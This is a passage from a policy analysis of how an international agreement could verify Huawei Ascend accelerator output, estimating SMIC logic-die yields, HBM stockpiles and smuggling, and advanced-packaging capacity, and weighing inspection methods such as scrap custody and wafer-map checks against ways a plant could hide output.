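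Yield also tends to climb as a plant processes more wafers, because engineers trace failures to particular machines or steps and fix them. This improvement is called the yield learning curve. CSIS notes that low volume and a shortage of inspection and measurement tools slowed SMIC's learning. Morgan Stanley expected SMIC's 910B yield to rise from 30% in 2025 to 70% by 2027, according to Wccftech's *Morgan Stanley Guts SMIC's Huawei AI GPU Revenue By More Than 50%*. In the Poisson model, that means cutting the defect density from 0.18 to 0.054, about half Nvidia's at TSMC in 2020. CSIS also expects a large improvement but doubts that SMIC will match TSMC's best 7 nm yields, which relied on EUV, so 70% looks optimistic.

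A plant can hide output by underreporting how much its yield improves with experience. Suppose its yield is 40% when the agreement starts and climbs steadily to 55% over a year, but it keeps declaring 40%. It would hide 360,000 dies that year, enough for 180,000 accelerators. A flat yield on a busy line ought to make inspectors suspicious, so a more careful plant would declare a yield that rises, but more slowly than the true one.

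Understating wafer yield can hide output in the same way, but on a smaller scale. If the 100 wafers a month that the line writes off were usable, they would hold 4,400 good dies a month at a 55% die yield, enough for about 26,000 accelerators a year.

### What outsiders think SMIC's yield is

No outsider has published a measurement of SMIC's yield. The public figures come from anonymous sources and analysts' models, and most are for the 910B die in 2025.

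In February 2025 the Financial Times, citing two anonymous people, reported a yield of nearly 40% for Huawei's Ascend 910C, twice the figure that CSIS's sources gave. Tsai and Li relayed that figure and Huawei's goal of 60% in *Huawei Ascend 910C reportedly hits 40% yield, turns profitable*. CSIS's sources said the newspaper was wrong, and CSIS suggested that the newspaper's informants may have counted dies that work at reduced performance. That explanation is plausible because counting dies with one core switched off is enough to raise a 20% yield to 46%.

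Bank analysts' estimates fell between the others. Morgan Stanley estimated 30%, and the Japanese bank Mizuho estimated about 30% in a note quoted in Wccftech's *Mizuho*. The two banks may well have drawn on the same industry talk, so their agreement is weak evidence.

Other designs provide a little evidence. About four in five of the accelerator dies that SMIC makes for Cambricon miss their targets for properties such as defects, frequency and voltage, according to Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026*. In April 2026 Fedasiuk and Torres cited yields as low as 20% for SMIC's 5 nm process, but that process is newer and needs more exposures per layer, so the figure is weak evidence about 7 nm yields. CSIS put SMIC's yield on Huawei's phone processors at 50–70%. If those dies are about the size of the Kirin 9020, CSIS's 20% yield for the 910B implies a phone processor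 yield of 72% in the Poisson model and 64% in the clustered model with α = 2, so the two CSIS figures are roughly consistent.

Published yield estimates for the 910B range from 20% to 40%, and the same number of wafers would produce twice as many good dies at 40% as at 20%. Part of this difference may come from the use of two definitions of yield.

### Ascend output, 2024 to 2026

Published figures for Huawei's output vary more widely. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the US Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told a House subcommittee that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 Ascend chips that year. He didn't publish a method. Three months later Patel and colleagues dismissed a "reported" figure of 200,000 as far too low.

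| Year | Ascend units | Source | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 507,000 | Patel and colleagues, September 2025 | Analysts' supply-chain data |
| 2025 | 200,000 or fewer | Kessler, June 2025 | Government assessment of capacity |
| 2025 | 400,000 | Tsai and Li, relaying the Financial Times | Huawei's reported plan: 100,000 910Cs and 300,000 910Bs |
| 2025 | over 700,000 | Mizuho, via Wccftech | Bank estimate |
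| 2025 | 805,000 | Patel and colleagues, September 2025 | Analysts' data and forecast |
| 2025 | 800,000 | Epoch AI, 2026 | Estimate after the year's end |
| 2026 | under 1 million | Patel and colleagues, September 2025 | Forecast from memory supply without new foreign HBM |
| 2026 | 1.5 million | Epoch AI, 2026 | Model of each source of memory |

The 2025 figures differ by a factor of four, and yield can't account for most of that. Raising the yield from CSIS's 20% to the Financial Times's 40% would only double the output from the same number of wafers. The Financial Times also reported the highest yield but a plan for 400,000 units, while Mizuho gave a lower yield and more than 700,000 units.

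Yield matters little here partly because the number of wafers is also unknown. The SMIC output that Patel and colleagues expected for 2025 comes to roughly 2.5 million dies, which would take about 13,000 wafers a month at a 20% yield or about 6,500 at 40%. SMIC had the capacity for either, and no outsider knows how many wafers it allocated to Ascend chips. An analyst who assumes a low yield can therefore reach the same output estimate as one who assumes a high yield by assuming more wafers.

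The stock of TSMC dies explains more of the gap. Fedasiuk and Torres say that most of the 800,000 units shipped in 2025 used those dies, and SMIC's yield has no effect on dies TSMC had already made. Kessler's figure of 200,000 was for production capacity. If he meant only what Huawei could get from SMIC, it could be compatible with shipments several times larger, but that is a guess about his meaning.

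Memory explains most of the gap for 2026. Patel and colleagues thought that CXMT could make enough HBM for only 250,000–300,000 Ascend 910Cs in 2026. Epoch AI's model has Chinese HBM supporting nearly as many units, 240,000, though of a different chip. Epoch AI reaches 1.5 million by adding 750,000 units that use ordinary, slower memory, 430,000 that use leftover and smuggled foreign HBM, and 80,000 that use newly smuggled HBM. Patel and colleagues thought SMIC could supply dies for over 5 million 910Cs if memory were unlimited.

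These counts are hard to reconcile with the reported target of 1.6 million dies for 2026. Every chip in Epoch AI's mix has two compute dies, so 1.5 million chips need about 3 million dies. Even if leftover TSMC dies supplied all the 910Cs, SMIC would have to make more than 2 million dies for the Ascend 950s. It could make that many because those dies are smaller. At the worst density in the table above, it would need about 3,300 wafers a month, though its yield on the newer process it uses for the 950 could be lower still.

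Long production times also make the annual totals harder to interpret. SMIC and its partners take about eight months to turn a blank wafer into a packaged Ascend, according to JP Morgan estimates in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*. An accelerator Huawei finished in January 2026 probably started as a wafer around May 2025.

So false yields would be hard to spot in public output figures. The 360,000 accelerators a year hidden at the 5,000-wafer line would be well below the difference between Kessler's figure and Mizuho's.

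### The argument that yield defeats accounting

A sceptic of the whole approach could argue as follows:

1. Inspectors can count the wafers on a declared line, and therefore the dies printed on them.
2. The number of good dies depends on yield, and anything from 20% to about 50% would be believable for a die the size of the 910B.
3. Only an electrical test can tell a good die from a dead one, and the plant runs the test.
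4. Inspectors therefore can't tell a low yield from a false one.
5. A gap of a few points supplies enough accelerators to matter.
6. So a plant's accounts can balance perfectly while it diverts a large part of its output.

Much of this argument is right. The range of plausible yields is wide and will stay wide while SMIC is still improving its process. Invoices wouldn't narrow it much, because foundries usually charge by the wafer, so Huawei's bill would be the same at a 40% yield as at 55%. The fifth premise needs a qualification, because a hidden logic die still needs memory and a packaging line to become an accelerator. But a state could store the dies until it had both.

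The fourth premise is the weak one, because a false yield changes a die's label but the die still physically exists. In the running example, the line prints 400,000 dies a month and declares 160,000 good, so there should be 240,000 failed dies in the scrap. There are only 180,000, because the plant has removed the other 60,000. At about 1.2 grams per die, the scrap is 72 kg short each month.

The sceptic's argument therefore works only if nobody checks the scrap. If inspectors do check it, the plant has to find another 60,000 dead dies a month to fill the gap. That wouldn't be hard at first. A line with a 20% yield produces 320,000 dead dies a month, so one month of scrap from before the agreement would cover more than five months of cheating. An undeclared batch of wafers would supply more. Inspectors would need a way to show that the scrapped dies came from the declared wafers.

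### Checking the yield inside the plant

Several checks could do this if the agreement gave inspectors access to the plant. Most adapt practices chipmakers already use for their own reasons. Nobody is known to have used any of them to police an arms agreement on chips.

Inspectors could pick finished wafers at random and watch the plant run the wafer test on them. The plant can't make those wafers worse after the fact, so the sample would show the true yield as long as the plant ran the test honestly. If yield varies from wafer to wafer with a standard deviation of 10 points, a sample of 20 wafers a month would measure the average to within about 4.5 points. That is enough to expose a 15-point lie but marginal for a 5-point one. Over a year, the same sampling would expose a steady gap of 2 points between reported and true yield. Measuring yield to within 1 point in a single month would take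 nearly 400 wafers, or 8% of the line's output.

The test is easier to rig than the sample. A plant could use dirty probe needles, the wrong temperature, or speed requirements so strict that good dies fail. Inspectors would have to approve the test program and its pass limits, and run a reference wafer whose results they already knew. Buyers of military and aerospace parts have long sent inspectors to witness tests at suppliers, but those suppliers want to show that their parts work. No one seems to have tried to design a test for a plant that wants its dies to look bad.

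Electronic test maps are already routine. The tester records a result for every die by row and column, and the packaging equipment reads this map to decide which dies to pick up. If the plant hid 60,000 good dies by marking them as failures, it would need a second, true map for its hidden packaging line. More than a quarter of the truly good dies would appear as dead, and the plant would have to make those failures look real. Real failures gather near the wafer's edge, along a scratch, or at the same spot in every exposure because of a flaw in the mask, so failures scattered at random would stand out. However, the plant could copy realistic patterns from its own past maps. The maps would be far more useful to inspectors if the tester sent them a copy, or at least a digital fingerprint of each file, before anyone at the plant could edit it, but this is only an idea.

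An agreement could directly address the scrap problem by keeping failed dies in custody instead of destroying them. Secure destruction of scrap is already an established service, partly because rejected chips are often sold as good ones. Storage space would not be an obstacle, since a year's failures from the 5,000-wafer line, 2.9 million dies, would come to about 1.5 cubic metres of silicon, plus trays.

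A neater way to check yield is to count the holes left in the dicing film. During dicing, the wafer sits on a sheet of sticky film in a metal frame, and a machine then lifts off the good dies and leaves the failures behind. With 80 dies per wafer, a 40% yield leaves 32 holes and a 55% yield leaves 44, which a camera could count. A plant that got 55% but reported 40% would have to put 12 dead dies back on every frame, for 5,000 frames a month. The right machine could do this, but a mark on each die would make it much harder. The mark would have to be physical, perhaps made by laser on the back before dicing, because the electronic identity that many chipmakers burn into a die can't be read if the die is too damaged to power up. Makers of some small phone components already mark their dies this way, but sealing the leftover frames for inspection has no precedent.

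Re-testing a sample of the scrap would catch a plant that mislabels good dies and leaves them in the bin to collect later. If a quarter of the 240,000 dies declared as failures each month actually worked, a random sample of 11 would have a better than 95% chance of including at least one. If only 1% worked, or 2,400 dies, inspectors would need to test 299 to be equally sure of finding one. One working die wouldn't prove cheating, because chipmakers themselves re-test failures and recover a few that failed only because of poor contact with the test needles. A re-test also wouldn't catch a plant that had already removed its good dies and filled the bin with real dead ones, so inspectors would need to use the marks as well.

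Finally, inspectors could compare the declared yield with the plant's own defect data. Fabs inspect some wafers between steps, and their engineers routinely match the defects they find against the dies that later fail. If the records showed 0.09 killer defects per cm² and the plant declared a 40% yield, inspectors could in principle tell that the declared yield was too low. But defect density gives only a rough estimate of yield. At a measured density of 0.12, the Poisson formula predicts a 45% yield and the clustered formula with α = 2 predicts 51%. That difference, from the choice of formula alone, amounts to about 145,000 accelerators a year. Many defects don't kill the die, dies that fail on speed often have no visible defect, and SMIC has been short of inspection tools. The tools also have measurement errors, and Patel and Ahmad say that this uncertainty can use up more than a quarter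 of the total error that a process step allows.

The phone processors might give a better comparison. They share the accelerators' machines, so they should have about the same defect density. Under the Poisson model, a Kirin-sized die should yield about 83% if the plant's accelerator dies really yield 40%, and about 88% if they actually yield 55%. A plant that understated its accelerator yield would have to understate its phone yield to match, which would mean false wafer maps and missing scrap for a product it wasn't trying to hide. The five-point gap is small, and innocent differences between the two designs could explain it, but a line that makes millions of phone dies a month would at least give inspectors a very precise figure to start from.

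## Counting high-bandwidth memory

A state that diverted 60,000 working logic dies a month, as in the running example, would still need high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to put beside them. HBM has few uses outside accelerators and has been much scarcer in China than logic dies. So inspectors who can't determine SMIC's yield could check whether China has enough HBM for the accelerators it might be hiding.

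### How a stack is built, and why it often fails

A memory maker starts with specially designed DRAM wafers. It etches deep holes into the silicon and fills them with copper to form through-silicon vias. Then it glues each wafer to a carrier and grinds it down to about 50 micrometres to expose the copper on the back. After cutting the wafer into dies, it stacks eight or twelve of them on a base die, which handles the traffic between memory and processor. Tiny solder bumps join each layer to the next.

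Stacking makes room for far more connections than ordinary memory has. A stack of HBM3E, the generation CXMT is now trying to make, has 1,024 data lines and can move about 1.2 terabytes a second, according to Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory*. With the usual 24-gigabit dies, a stack of eight holds 24 GB and a stack of twelve holds 36 GB.

Makers test the DRAM dies before stacking, so that one dead die doesn't waste seven good ones. They can't test the joins until they have made them. If each layer has the same chance p of bonding properly, and one bad layer ruins the stack, then a stack of n layers has

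yield = pⁿ

| Chance that one layer bonds | 8-layer stack | 12-layer stack |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 92% | 89% |
| 96% | 72% | 61% |
| 90% | 43% | 28% |
| 84% | 25% | 12% |

The per-layer success rates in the third and fourth rows look respectable but give very low yields for finished stacks. In October 2026 two people familiar with CXMT's plans told Reuters that its HBM3E yield was 20–30%, against about 70% at South Korea's SK Hynix (The Standard's *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields*). If those figures describe finished eight-layer stacks, CXMT bonds each layer successfully about 84% of the time and SK Hynix about 96%. The model is too simple because it assumes every loss comes from bonding, when dies can also crack during thinning or run too slowly once stacked. But it explains why CXMT would avoid taller stacks for now, and Epoch AI also thinks CXMT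 is more likely to be mass-producing eight-layer stacks than twelve-layer ones.

### The cap

Each accelerator design takes a fixed number of stacks, so the memory supply sets a ceiling:

accelerators ≤ (stacks held at the start + stacks made + stacks acquired) / stacks per accelerator

*High-Bandwidth Memory* (Grunewald and Akula, 2026) reports that the Ascend 910C uses eight stacks. The chip's 128 GB capacity confirms this, because the Samsung stacks Huawei stockpiled hold 16 GB each. The 30,000 accelerators made each month in the running example therefore need 240,000 stacks, or about 2.9 million a year. Packages that fail also use up stacks, so at the 75% packaging yield that CSIS's sources gave, those 240,000 stacks would produce only 22,500 working accelerators.

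In September 2025 Patel and colleagues forecast that CXMT would make about 2 million stacks in 2026. The hidden accelerators alone would have needed over 40% more than that. Misreporting yield at SMIC doesn't increase the memory supply, so a state relying on domestic stacks would not have had enough for the hidden accelerators even if it had left its declared ones with none.

Undeclared HBM is also harder to pass off as meant for other products than undeclared logic dies, which a fab could claim were for phones. Tens of millions of phones need a chip from SMIC's 7 nm line, while the network processors that use HBM are far fewer. If inspectors found 10,000 undeclared stacks in a warehouse, the owner would have trouble explaining them.

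### Stacks bought before the ban

The United States announced controls on HBM exports to China on 2 December 2024 and required full compliance by 31 December. Chinese firms had months of warning. Patel and colleagues estimate that these firms stockpiled 13 million stacks, 11.4 million of them directly from Samsung, including 7 million in the month between the announcement and the deadline. At eight stacks each, 13 million is enough for about 1.6 million 910Cs.

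Epoch AI estimated the remaining stacks by subtraction, in effect a material balance done from outside. It assumed that Huawei received 80% of the stacks, or 10.4 million. In late 2024 and 2025, Huawei made 300,000 910Bs with four stacks each and 610,000 910Cs with eight each. These working accelerators contain 6.1 million stacks, but making them would have used 7.6 million if one package in five failed. That would have left about 2.8 million stacks at the start of 2026, enough for 280,000 more 910Cs at the same failure rate.

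Those 2.8 million stacks would supply the hidden line in the running example for almost a year, and they would take up only about a quarter of a cubic metre, not counting trays. The figure depends heavily on the guess about Huawei's share. If Huawei got 70% of the stacks, 1.5 million would be left, and if it got 90%, 4.1 million. The difference of 1.3 million in either direction equals several months of hidden production.

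Inspectors could do better than this, because the sellers were foreign. Samsung should know how many stacks it shipped and to whom, and the industry standard for HBM provides for an electronically readable serial number and manufacturing date on each stack. With the seller's help, inspectors could ask for a batch by serial number.

Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up the stockpile of foreign HBM during 2026. If that is right, only a small amount would be left to count at the start of an agreement that began in 2027.

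### Stacks recovered from other packages

The US rule covered HBM sold by itself but not HBM packaged with a processor, as IFP pointed out. According to Grunewald and Akula, several Taiwanese companies reportedly exploited this gap in late 2024 and early 2025 by loosely attaching Samsung stacks to very simple processors. Once the packages reached China, someone could remove the memory and put it into an accelerator. Patel and colleagues named two of the suppliers, CoAsia Electronics and Faraday. In September 2025 they thought this trade had stopped, because the two companies' revenue had returned to normal.

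Smuggling evidently continued. In November 2026, *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026) relayed a report by The Information, a technology news site, that HBM was reaching China through decoy processors and Hong Kong, and that Huawei was telling some clients to find their own HBM. The Standard also reports that Chinese chipmakers were buying it through unofficial channels, where it can cost several times the normal price.

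The amount of smuggled HBM is very uncertain. Epoch AI took the monthly revenue of the two Samsung distributors, treated anything above the normal level as sales of smuggled HBM, and converted the money into memory at an assumed $15 per gigabyte. On that basis, stacks smuggled in 2025 left Huawei with enough memory for another 150,000 910Cs in 2026. Epoch AI calls the estimate highly speculative. A distributor's revenue can jump for legitimate reasons, and the method misses smugglers who don't publish monthly accounts.

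Clients who bring their own memory would make an agreement harder to verify. Inspectors would need to follow stacks from dozens of small buyers to the packaging line, rather than audit one large account at Huawei. Barring packaging plants from accepting stacks without a recorded origin would help, at least at declared plants.

### What China makes itself

Forecasts of China's HBM output in 2026 range from about 1.5 million to 7 million stacks. Patel and colleagues' forecast of 2 million is near the bottom. Epoch AI expects Chinese HBM to supply 240,000 accelerators, all of them Ascend 950DTs, the HBM version of Huawei's newer accelerator, with four stacks each. Allowing for packaging losses and CXMT's other customers, that implies about 1.5 million stacks in all. Grunewald and Akula forecast 7 million "dies", enough for about 600,000 accelerators with eight stacks each. Their arithmetic only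 works if "dies" means finished stacks, since 7 million single DRAM dies would make fewer than 900,000 stacks.

News from late in the year fits the lower figures better. Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (2026) reported in November that no Chinese manufacturer could yet produce HBM in volume. CXMT had sent samples of HBM3, the generation before HBM3E, to Huawei and HBM3E to several other designers. It expected limited HBM3E production by the end of the year. One of Reuters's sources said the HBM3E performed more like SK Hynix's HBM3 in tests. Reuters also reported that Huawei, Cambricon and two other Chinese designers had raised accelerator prices by 20–50% as memory costs hindered efforts to increase output.

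CXMT is building an HBM packaging plant in Shanghai, which Tom's Hardware says will cost at least $2.5 billion and handle "about 30,000 units a month". Nobody has publicly defined a unit, and the count depends heavily on the definition. If a unit is a finished stack, the plant would make 360,000 stacks a year, enough for 45,000 910C accelerators. At Epoch AI's figure of $15 per gigabyte, a year's output of 24 GB stacks would sell for only about $130 million, a very poor return on a $2.5 billion plant.

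The plant makes much more sense if a unit is a wafer. If an HBM die covers about 120 mm², the formula used earlier for logic dies gives about 530 dies per wafer, enough for 66 eight-layer stacks before losses. Thirty thousand wafers a month would then give nearly 2 million candidate stacks, of which 400,000 to 600,000 would work at CXMT's reported yields. According to Epoch AI, SemiAnalysis also expects CXMT to devote 30,000 wafers a month to HBM by the end of 2026. "Wafers" is therefore the more likely reading, but an inspector should get written confirmation.

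By the same calculation, the difference between a 20% and a 30% yield at 30,000 wafers a month is about 200,000 stacks, most of the number needed in the running example. A memory plant could understate its yield and divert good stacks, just as a fab could with logic dies, so the checks on scrap would have to cover memory plants too.

Stacking may also happen in several places. Patel and colleagues report that the big foreign memory makers do these steps themselves, but that in China packaging firms such as JCET and Tongfu are building lines to stack CXMT's wafers. Kaifa, which packages and tests DRAM, plans to spend $273 million on expanding its high-end memory packaging, according to Yicai Global's *China's Kaifa Surges on USD273 Million AI Memory Chip Packaging Expansion Plan* (2026). A count would need to cover all of these sites, though each handover between firms leaves records at both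 that can be compared.

### Huawei's unnamed supplier

In 2025 Huawei announced two kinds of HBM of its own design, but it has no memory fab and hasn't said who makes them. This leaves a serious gap in any outside count, because Huawei apparently already has the memory. Its 950DT chip was running at scale on Huawei's cloud service by August 2026, according to 聯合新聞網's *華為新 AI 晶片訂單爆發 昇騰 950DT 交貨已排到明年下半年* (2026), a Taiwanese news report. If Chinese makers weren't known to be producing HBM in volume, either someone was making more than outsiders knew or the first 950DTs used smuggled stacks.

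CXMT is the obvious candidate to make the memory, though Grunewald and Akula also thought Huawei might make it itself with collaborators. XMC, a Wuhan foundry, has been building an HBM line since early 2024 that is meant to handle 3,000 wafers a month. Tom's Hardware found no confirmed production there, but Epoch AI models XMC's output as a tenth of CXMT's. Another possibility is SwaySure, a memory company that Patel and colleagues describe as a Huawei affiliate. Jim Handy, a memory analyst, told Tom's Hardware he doubted its planned 28 nm line could make HBM.

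Huawei is due to present its memory research at a chip design conference in San Francisco in February 2027, according to Yicai Global's *Huawei, CXMT Challenge South Korean Rivals in Advanced Memory Chip Research* (2026). The presentation may reveal more about the design, but not necessarily about the factory. Under an agreement, Huawei would have to name its suppliers before anyone could calculate a cap.

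### Turning ordinary DRAM lines over to HBM

CXMT runs three DRAM fabs that can each process about 100,000 wafers a month. Most of that capacity makes memory for phones, computers and servers, but it could make HBM dies instead. This is the most worrying exception to the cap because the resulting accelerators would lose no performance.

A finished wafer of phone memory can't become HBM because it lacks the vias. CXMT would have to start the wafers with an HBM design and have the equipment to etch and fill the vias, thin the wafers and stack the dies. In September 2025 Patel and colleagues said CXMT hadn't yet built out the tooling to convert its standard lines, but they considered it inevitable. They calculated that China could make tens of millions of stacks with less than half of its wafer capacity. One analysis cited by Grunewald and Akula found that CXMT had probably already bought enough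 equipment for its HBM production through 2026 or 2027, so foreign suppliers' recent sales might not reveal a conversion.

Converting to HBM makes little commercial sense at the moment. CXMT's gross margin on its main business was nearly 85% in the first half of 2026, and HBM is expensive to make when three-quarters of it fails. Neither would matter much to a government that wanted hidden accelerators.

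At a 25% yield, the 240,000 stacks a month in the running example would take about 14,500 wafers, or 5% of what CXMT's three fabs can process. Those wafers would be easy to hide among wafers of phone memory, but the work would be much harder to hide on the stacking lines, which would have to handle three failed stacks for every good one. Inspectors should therefore start counting memory when wafers get their vias, and should not count ordinary DRAM.

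### Accelerators that use other memory

A designer can also avoid HBM. LPDDR, the low-power memory in phones, is slower, but CXMT makes it in huge quantities. Epoch AI thinks Huawei's Ascend 950PR probably uses something close to LPDDR, partly because a purported image of the package shows the memory too far from the compute dies for HBM. But Tom's Hardware says a card built on the 950PR has 112 GB of HBM. Epoch AI says CXMT could have designed a hybrid of the two for Huawei. An agreement would need to define HBM by its construction or bandwidth, because companies choose what to call their memory.

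Half of the Ascends in Epoch AI's 2026 forecast are 950PRs, and a cap based on HBM would miss all of them.

| Accelerator | HBM stacks | Memory | Bandwidth | H100e each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910C | 8 | 128 GB | 3.2 TB/s | about 0.8 |
| Ascend 950DT (smaller version) | 4 | 96 GB | 4 TB/s | about 0.5 |
| Ascend 950PR | probably none | 128 GB | 1.6 TB/s | about 0.5 |

The 950PR and 950DT use the same compute dies, so they have the same peak arithmetic speed and the same value in H100 equivalents (H100e). However, the 950PR has 60% less memory bandwidth. This matters most when a language model is generating text. For each token, or fragment of a word, the chip has to read the model's active weights from memory. If those weights take up 80 GB, one reading takes 20 milliseconds at the 950DT's bandwidth and 50 at the 950PR's. Each reading can serve many users at once, but the 950PR still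 completes far fewer readings per second.

The penalty is much smaller when a model reads a prompt, because the chip does more arithmetic on each byte it fetches. Huawei sells the 950PR for that job. Patel and colleagues consider LPDDR unsuitable for serving leading models at scale and for modern reinforcement learning, a training method in which a model generates large amounts of text and learns from the results. They may be right, but a state that can't get HBM would be choosing between LPDDR accelerators and none, so a register should list them like any other accelerator.

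A given supply of stacks also yields more accelerators when each one needs fewer. The 950DT uses half as many stacks as the 910C but has more bandwidth because its memory is newer. A supply of 240,000 stacks would be enough for 30,000 910Cs, with a total computing power of about 24,000 H100e, or 60,000 950DTs, with about 30,000 H100e. Halving the stacks per accelerator therefore doubles the number of accelerators but adds only about a quarter to their total computing power. The two designs can't share stacks, so inspectors would keep a separate account for each generation. Epoch AI notes that the old 16 GB Samsung stacks don't fit the 950DT.

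Huawei could in principle cut the memory per chip further. A 910C with four of its eight stacks would keep all its arithmetic speed but have 64 GB of memory running at 1.6 TB/s, no faster than the 950PR's. With fewer stacks, the chip would spend more and more of its time waiting for data.

The most exotic alternative is to bond DRAM directly onto the logic die. The connections then spread across the whole face of the die instead of running along its edges, so the bandwidth could match or beat that of HBM, but capacity would be lower. At the density of a 24-gigabit HBM die, one layer of DRAM covering both of the 950's compute dies would hold about 20 GB, a fifth of what the smaller 950DT carries. More layers would add memory but also trap heat above a chip that already runs hot. PieceMakers, a memory designer, is pursuing this approach for chips that run finished models. Huawei plans to stack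 dies in its Ascend line only from 2030, and mainly to stack logic. Such a chip would not show up in a count of HBM stacks, though its DRAM would still have to pass through a bonding line.

### Memory or logic dies

An agreement that could count only logic dies or only HBM should count logic dies, because every accelerator needs one and about half of this year's Ascends may not need HBM. But for accelerators with HBM, which are the best suited to training and running large models, counting memory is the tighter check today. HBM supply is small, the old stock came from companies that kept records abroad, and there is no phone market for HBM that could conceal undeclared production.

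That advantage will shrink as CXMT grows. Its HBM capacity should rise from 30,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026 to 100,000 in 2028, according to the SemiAnalysis figures that Epoch AI uses. The Korea Times' *China's memory makers are catching up. What happens when they do?* (2026) reports a Morgan Stanley estimate that CXMT's total capacity could reach 500,000 wafers a month by then. The running example's 14,500 wafers would be nearly half of CXMT's monthly HBM capacity at the end of 2026. If CXMT reached SK Hynix's 70% yield by 2028, the same 240,000 stacks would take only about 5,200 wafers, or 5% of its monthly HBM capacity and 1% of its total monthly capacity.

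A false yield would also become easier to hide as production grows. At 30,000 wafers a month, CXMT would have to understate its yield by 12 points to hide 240,000 stacks, which would be hard to do credibly when the true yield is about 25%. At 100,000 wafers a month, an understatement of less than 4 points would be enough. An agreement signed in 2027 could rely on the memory count for a year or two, but its system for logic dies should be working before CXMT's new plants reach full capacity.

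## Advanced packaging as the place to count

Advanced packaging lines join logic dies and memory stacks into working accelerators. An inspector there could count finished products without estimating SMIC's or CXMT's yield. The inspector could also use this count to check earlier counts of logic dies and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) stacks, because every Ascend 910C that leaves the line should account for two logic dies and eight HBM stacks.

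### How the parts go together

Each HBM stack has 1,024 data lines, so a 910C needs more than 8,000 of them between its memory and its logic, plus power and ground. The interposer carries these connections because an ordinary circuit board can't fit wires that close together. Epoch AI describes the usual kind of interposer as a passive silicon die, which means it has dense copper wiring but does no computing.

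TSMC calls its version of the process CoWoS, for chip-on-wafer-on-substrate. A machine places tested logic dies and memory stacks face down on an uncut wafer of interposers. Thousands of micro-bumps, tiny copper posts tipped with solder and spaced roughly 40 micrometres apart, connect each part to the wiring below. The plant melts the solder, fills the gaps with resin and moulds a protective layer around the parts. Then it grinds the back of the wafer to expose the interposers' vertical wires, adds larger bumps and saws the wafer into pieces. Each piece goes onto a package substrate, a small multilayer board of resin and copper that spreads the connections out far enough for a normal circuit board. Finally, the plant adds a lid and tests the accelerator.

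The choice of interposer affects who can do this work:

- A silicon interposer is itself a chip, though a crude one. Making it takes lithography, etching and copper-filled vias, so a packaging firm needs a fab to supply it or fab-like equipment of its own. The process can be decades old, and China has many fabs that could manage it.
- An organic interposer replaces the silicon with layers of polymer and copper that a packaging firm can build up itself. The wires are coarser and the material warps more with heat, but the firm no longer depends on a fab.
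- A bridge is a sliver of silicon that sits only under the gap between two neighbouring dies. IAPS notes that Intel's version, EMIB, avoids the cost of a large interposer. The firm needs much less silicon but has to embed each bridge very precisely.

### The case for counting here

A bare logic die can't do useful work, so every accelerator has to go through packaging. If only a few lines can package high-end accelerators, a small team of inspectors could cover them all. The products leaving those lines are almost exactly what the register lists. Because a packaging plant tests dies and memory stacks before joining them, it should scrap far fewer parts than a fab does, which leaves less scrap to hide good parts among.

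This is a better case than any fab or memory plant can offer, but none of the four claims is completely true.

### Accelerators with simpler packages

Every accelerator needs a package, but only some need an advanced one. Advanced packages have fine wiring mainly to connect HBM. The Ascend 950PR probably uses something closer to phone memory, which could sit on an ordinary substrate, but its two compute dies still have to be connected. A designer who used one logic die and phone memory could avoid fine-pitch joining, but the chip would be weaker.

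950PRs make up half of the accelerators in Epoch AI's forecast for 2026, and a count that covered only CoWoS-type lines might miss them all. To include them, inspectors would have to cover every line that packages large logic dies, and there are far more of those.

Huawei may also move its HBM chips to organic interposers, since that would spare it a silicon step, but outsiders have little firm evidence of its choice. In *Inside China’s Advanced Packaging Rush*, an analyst's newsletter, Liao argues that Chinese firms are not simply copying CoWoS but are also pursuing other techniques, including glass substrates and fan-out, a method that builds the wiring around the die. If Huawei did switch, inspectors could no longer count silicon interposers, and more firms could join the chips together. Inspectors could still count finished packages at the end of the line.

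Huawei's best chips, by contrast, are likely to depend more on advanced packaging. Huawei's roadmap has performance doubling twice between the Ascend 950 and the 970, due in 2028, while Epoch AI expects SMIC's next process to fit only about 20% more transistors into the same area. If the rest of the gain had to come from more silicon, each package would need about 3.3 times as much logic area. Epoch AI calls this largely a packaging roadmap. A state would therefore need a very good packaging line to make the strongest accelerators in secret, but not to make weaker ones.

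### How many lines can do the work

Huawei doesn't say who packages the Ascend, and there is no reliable public figure for those firms' monthly capacity. Liao names five Chinese companies moving into advanced packaging: JCET, Tongfu Microelectronics, Huatian Technology, SJ Semiconductor and Forehope. SJ Semiconductor, which began as a joint venture between SMIC and JCET, is the strongest candidate for packaging the Ascend. In June 2025 DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese technology publication, named it with TSMC and the American firm Amkor among the companies whose expansion would ease global supply of CoWoS-type packaging. Patel and colleagues report that Huawei wants to own its packaging, as it does its chip designs.

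Huawei's output gives a rough idea of the capacity. The dies and memory stacks in a 910C cover about 2,300 mm². If the interposer is 2,500 mm², a 300 mm wafer holds 15 to 20 interposers, depending on their shape. Patel and colleagues expected 805,000 Ascends for 2025. If all were 910Cs, packaged at the 75% yield that CSIS's sources gave for that chip, they would have taken about 4,500 to 6,000 interposer wafers a month.

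For 2026, Epoch AI's estimate is 1.5 million units. If all of them were as large as a 910C, which they are not, they would take about 11,000 wafers a month at most. DIGITIMES's forecasts show how small this is:

| Packaging, in interposer wafers a month | Amount | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| World CoWoS-type capacity, 2026 average | about 109,000 | DIGITIMES forecast of 1.313 million for the year |
| TSMC, end of 2026 | 88,000 | DIGITIMES forecast |
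| All Ascends, 2026 | 11,000 at most | Calculated from Epoch AI's unit estimate |
| All Ascends, 2025 | 4,500–6,000 | Calculated from Patel and colleagues' unit forecast |
| Hidden line for 60,000 dies a month | 1,500–2,000 | Calculated from the running example |

TSMC's packaging capacity grows through the year, and at its average level the forecasts leave about 30,000 wafers a month for all other companies combined. Huawei's Ascend chips would need at most about a third of that. Packaging therefore doesn't look like what is limiting Huawei, which fits Patel and colleagues' view that memory is.

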